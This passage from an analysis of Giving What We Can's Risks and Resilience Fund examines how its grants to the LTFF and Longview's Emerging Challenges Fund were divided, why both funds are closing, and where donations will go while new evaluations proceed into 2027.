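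GWWC has not published enough to divide the LTFF's $50 even this roughly. The literature review cost $6,000 for a month, or about $200 a day, so $50 would buy about a quarter of a day of similar work. The donor can reasonably assume little more than that the money went towards AI safety, probably to an individual or a small new project.

The timing also depended on when the donor gave. If the $100 had been part of the balance that GWWC began paying out in July 2025, the ECF would have received its $50 that month and the LTFF would have received its share in December.

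### The fund's share of its recipients' money

Townsend wrote in 2023 that a large enough share might lead GWWC to change the equal split, but he did not say how large. By 2025 the ECF had probably reached a level at which a change was worth considering.

The Risks and Resilience Fund gave the ECF about $204,000 in 2024, equal to 16% of the grants the ECF announced for that year. In November 2025 Longview reported that 2,171 donors had contributed $1.5 million to the ECF during the year. By then GWWC had sent the ECF about $596,000 that year. The Risks and Resilience Fund supplied 40% of the ECF's donations if Longview's figure includes that money, or 28% if it counts only people who gave to the ECF directly.

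The ECF has received about $1.08 million in total from the Risks and Resilience Fund, equal to 31% of the $3.5 million it has granted since 2022. That percentage could understate the fund's share of the ECF's grantmaking since the fund began, because the $3.5 million includes earlier grants. It could also overstate the share, because the ECF may not have spent the latest payments yet.

The 2025 share was unusually high because of the July payment. Without that payment, it would still have been about 23% by the first way of counting. GWWC nevertheless kept the split equal through July 2026.

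There is a reasonable case for leaving the arrangement alone. Supplying a large share of the ECF's income matters mainly because a fund that receives more money may have to support weaker projects. Longview directed more than $50 million to over 50 projects in 2025, and the Risks and Resilience Fund's payments were only about 1% of that. Longview's staff were already investigating far more work than the ECF could fund. But only some of those projects had a case that was public and easy to follow, so the ECF could have run short of suitable grants long before Longview did. With a 30% or 40% share, GWWC could also have cut the ECF's income sharply by changing its mind.

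The Risks and Resilience Fund was much less important to the LTFF. It paid the LTFF about $1.08 million over roughly two and a half years, or about $430,000 a year. The LTFF granted about $9.1 million in the year to March 2023, and at that pace the payments would have covered about 5% of its grants. If the LTFF later halved its grantmaking, the share would have been closer to 10%.

Good Ventures, a foundation that works closely with Open Philanthropy, awarded EA Funds $5,026,513 in December 2023, nearly five times the total the LTFF has received from the Risks and Resilience Fund. The award was for regranting and operations across EA Funds, so the LTFF may have received only part of it.

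The LTFF still had about $3.7 million when it announced its closure in August 2026, more than three times the total the Risks and Resilience Fund had given it. It is therefore doubtful that the fund's last few payments supported projects the LTFF would otherwise have turned down for lack of money.

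## What happens now that both recipient funds are closing

Longview and the LTFF's managers both decided that their time was better spent on other work. Neither gave a shortage of money as a reason for closing.

### Why the funds are closing

Longview Philanthropy explains that running a public fund across several causes "requires sustained time and attention", and that its comparative advantage is in advising major donors. This is easy to believe, since the ECF's grants were only a small part of the money Longview directed. Small donors can still give to its Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund through GWWC's platform. Longview is making its last ECF grants in late 2026, using donations that reached GWWC by 30 September, and plans to publish a final report.

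The LTFF's managers had more reasons to close their fund. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* is a personal account by one manager, who warned that colleagues might disagree with parts of it. Few others were funding AI safety when the LTFF started in 2017. Since then, other grantmakers have set up large programmes for technical research, policy work and people changing careers, and funders are looking for ways to spend billions of dollars from employees of AI companies. Some of the managers also had projects that seemed more valuable than making grants. One of them, Oliver Habryka, had just started Lightcone Commons, a platform where funders share applications and split costs. The legal friction with CEA over unusual grants was another reason. The manager who wrote the account thought CEA's caution was reasonable but no longer wanted to work within it.

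These reasons reflect the LTFF manager's view that AI safety needs grantmakers who notice important ideas that others underrate. Many people in the field say it needs more hours of evaluators' time, but the manager thinks that need is smaller. The manager also thinks full-time grantmakers are badly placed to notice such ideas because they spend so little time building organisations or doing technical work. The LTFF therefore relied mostly on people who made grants on the side.

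EA Funds has instead chosen full-time staff for the LTFF's replacement, the Transformative AI Fund. Lowe Lundin heads it full-time, and it is hiring a second full-time grantmaker. Full-time staff should help with the slow replies and thin records that GWWC criticised in 2023, and the LTFF manager agrees that handling many small grants within CEA takes dedicated staff. It is less clear that they will choose better projects, and they could choose worse ones if the manager is right about where good judgement comes from.

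The manager argued against EA Funds keeping the LTFF name because the fund's record mostly reflected the judgement of particular people, and a new team would have inherited a reputation it had not earned.

### Spending the LTFF's last $3.7 million

The LTFF's managers decided to keep control of about three quarters of the remaining money, or $2.8 million, for existing applications and other longtermist projects. The other quarter, about $0.9 million, would go to the Transformative AI Fund as a seed grant. The managers expected to spend most of their share, about $2 million, through the first round of Lightcone Commons. They were considering other applications through their normal process.

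Lightcone Commons belongs to Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation that runs the online forum LessWrong. Its method comes from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another grantmaker, and works roughly as follows:

1. Evaluators list projects in the order in which they would fund them, and how much they would give before moving on to the next.
2. Funders read the evaluations and decide which evaluators to follow and how much money to put behind each. They can also pick projects themselves.
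3. When several funders want to support the same project, they split the cost in proportion to how much each is giving in the round.

Suppose the LTFF brings $2 million to a round, another funder brings $8 million, and both want a project to receive $100,000. The LTFF pays $20,000 and the other funder pays $80,000. If the LTFF wants the project to receive $150,000 and the other funder still wants it to receive $100,000, the LTFF pays the last $50,000 alone, for a total of $70,000.

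When funders share a field, each would like the others to pay first so that it can save its own money for projects that only it cares about. The rule is meant to solve this problem with a fixed formula, which leaves less to negotiate, although a funder could still rank a popular project low and hope that others will pay for it.

Lightcone Commons expected the first round to distribute $15 million to $25 million. The other funders included Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, two technology entrepreneurs who have long funded AI safety. By mid-November 2026, the platform had announced that the first round's grants were settled.

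Habryka was in an awkward position as both a manager of the LTFF and the founder of the platform that would receive its money. Lightcone normally charges funders 5% on top of their grants, 3% for the platform and 2% for the evaluators. It waived both fees for the LTFF, a saving of about $100,000 on a $2 million contribution. A commenter on the announcement welcomed the waiver but thought it didn't address the larger problem of bias in choosing grants. AI safety is a small field, and many recipients would be friends or former colleagues of the grantmakers. The commenter considered this inevitable and acceptable as long as everyone recognised it.

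The platform offers some protection, because participating funders can see all the applications and almost all the evaluations, and may notice a weak case for a friend's project. But they cannot block another funder's grant. The LTFF's donors were still relying on the managers' judgement.

### Did GWWC's donors help to seed the new fund?

GWWC does not yet rely on the Transformative AI Fund. *Effective Altruism Funds*, GWWC's profile of the new fund, explains that the research team's 2023 verdict on the LTFF does not apply to it because the managers are new and the remit is narrower. The fund works only on the transition to advanced AI. It typically gives $10,000 to $150,000 to individuals, new organisations and new projects, and rarely more than $300,000. Most of the money is for reducing catastrophic risks, with a minority for subjects such as digital sentience.

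Some money from the Risks and Resilience Fund may have gone to a fund that GWWC had not evaluated. GWWC sent the LTFF about $128,000 in June and July 2026, shortly before the closure. The LTFF's managers then divided a single remaining balance, and neither they nor GWWC have said whether the seed grant to that fund excluded donations from the Risks and Resilience Fund. If all $128,000 was still unspent and the managers treated every dollar alike, about $32,000 of it went into the seed grant. The true figure could be zero, or more than $32,000 if earlier payments were also unspent.

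The seed grant is some evidence that the LTFF's managers had confidence in the new team, but it is weaker evidence than a grant from an outside funder with plenty of other uses for the money. GWWC calls the grant a "positive signal", since the managers could have given the money to projects themselves. But they were leaving and wanted to finish spending without having to lower their standards much. The manager who announced the closure will also advise the new fund.

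### Where a donation goes now

How Giving What We Can (GWWC) uses a gift to the Risks and Resilience Fund depends on when it received the gift. Under the plan it published in 2026, GWWC sends donations received before October to the LTFF and the ECF for their final rounds, because it believes both can still spend the money well. The timing is tight for the LTFF. GWWC had not listed this last payment by early November, and Lightcone Commons had settled its first round by mid-November. Unless the LTFF committed the money in advance, it may have to use its normal process or a later round.

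GWWC has no evaluated grantmaker in this field that is still open to receive donations made from October onwards. It wanted to complete several evaluations in 2026 and approached eight candidates, but only Longview's Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund was available and ready. This time, GWWC chose what to study first based on availability rather than on where donors were already giving.

Giving What We Can aimed to have the results of its evaluation by December. In early November it still described the evaluation as under way, and it had not published a result by 5 December 2026.

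If the evaluation of the nuclear fund is positive, GWWC will recommend the fund to donors and will probably give it a share of the money received from October to December. GWWC does not expect to give it the whole balance, because nuclear policy is only one way to reduce catastrophic risk and the Risks and Resilience Fund is supposed to serve donors with different views. GWWC will hold the rest until it finishes a wider set of evaluations in early 2027. If the result is negative, it will hold all the money. GWWC expects to return to quarterly grants from the second quarter of 2027.

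### The case for the nuclear fund

The Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund pays for work such as wargames, forecasting, advice to policymakers and fellowships. It focuses on wars between major nuclear powers, which are the worst cases, and on weapons that might lead a country to strike first. Its two managers also helped manage the ECF, so the researchers should be able to build on GWWC's earlier study of Longview.

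Longview argues for its nuclear fund largely on the grounds that few others are paying for this work. Giving What We Can's profile of the fund, *Longview Philanthropy*, cites Longview's estimate that about 0.005% of philanthropy goes to reducing nuclear risk. The field's largest funder decided in 2020 to wind down its work, which cut funding in half. More recently, a group of funders called the Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers invited proposals from around the world. According to Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund*, the first call drew nearly 500 applications, and the consortium awarded $5.4 million, enough for only about 8% of the more than $68 million in proposals it considered promising.

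Given these figures, the nuclear fund could probably use more money. It is harder for GWWC to judge whether a wargame or a fellowship makes nuclear war less likely, and the figures help much less with that.

Donors who care mainly about AI could see part of their money go to nuclear policy. Most of the LTFF's money and more than half of the ECF's went to work on AI, but the only fund that could receive an October donation before the 2027 evaluations works on nuclear weapons. If GWWC gave that fund 40% of the balance, $40 of a $100 donation would go there and the other $60 would wait. GWWC has not said what share it plans to give.

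### Is it worth waiting?

Giving What We Can (GWWC) argues that holding the money is better than making "a less informed allocation sooner". Donors chose the fund so that they could be confident about where their money went, and GWWC does not think it can offer that confidence yet. The Transformative AI Fund has already agreed to an evaluation, and by early 2027 it should have made enough grants for GWWC to examine. Several other candidates may also be ready by then, though GWWC has not confirmed them.

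The delay may not be much longer than in 2024, when some donors waited five months or more. If GWWC finishes its evaluations on time and pays out in April 2027, a gift made in October 2026 will have been held for about six months.

Whether even this is worthwhile depends on how much better the eventual choice is. If the evaluations lead GWWC to a fund that does 20% more good per dollar, waiting is better unless a dollar's impact falls by more than about 17% in the meantime. It could fall that much in AI safety, where a small grant now may determine whether a new organisation exists by the time larger funders are looking to give billions. The evaluations may also fail to find a fund that is 20% better. In 2023 GWWC studied two funds and could not tell which was better. New evaluations would be most useful if they stopped GWWC from backing a bad fund.

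The work could also well take longer than planned. GWWC had hoped to evaluate Founders Pledge's fund well before now, and it had not re-examined the LTFF or the ECF by the time they announced they were closing.

GWWC accepts that the 2027 round might produce nothing it can rely on. In that case, it expects its researchers to choose grants themselves, after consulting a variety of experts, until they find a suitable evaluator. This would keep the money from going unspent indefinitely, but the fund would then operate mainly through an option that GWWC expected to use rarely.

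### Other places to give

GWWC still considers the Risks and Resilience Fund the best public option for donors who want their giving to follow the latest research, especially if they sympathize with several views of how to reduce catastrophic risk. Longview suggested the fund to the ECF's donors but said it had "not evaluated it in depth".

For people who want their money spent sooner or who have firmer views about what to support, GWWC lists three alternatives that it has not finished evaluating and does not currently recommend. The Transformative AI Fund is the obvious option for donors focused on AI. It has promised quarterly grant reports, the first due before the end of 2026, which may help donors judge it. The Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund is the narrowest of the three. Founders Pledge's Global Catastrophic Risks Fund has a wider remit, although some of its work is close to Longview's.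 Founders Pledge's *GCR Fund Impact Report* (2025) covers the same nuclear consortium, along with unofficial talks in which retired officials and other experts try to keep countries communicating during crises.

In September 2026, GWWC was also seeking new donors through a donation page made with Rational Animations, a YouTube channel that produces animated videos about subjects such as AI risk. GWWC told visitors that its team had "vetted the best giving options in this area" and would pass on their money every quarter. This was roughly true of a single gift made that month, which would go to the final rounds of two funds that GWWC had evaluated, though it had never examined some of the main alternatives. The page also encouraged recurring donations. If a donor started one in September, the first payment would go to those two funds, but payments from October onward would go into the balance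 that GWWC largely expected to hold until 2027.
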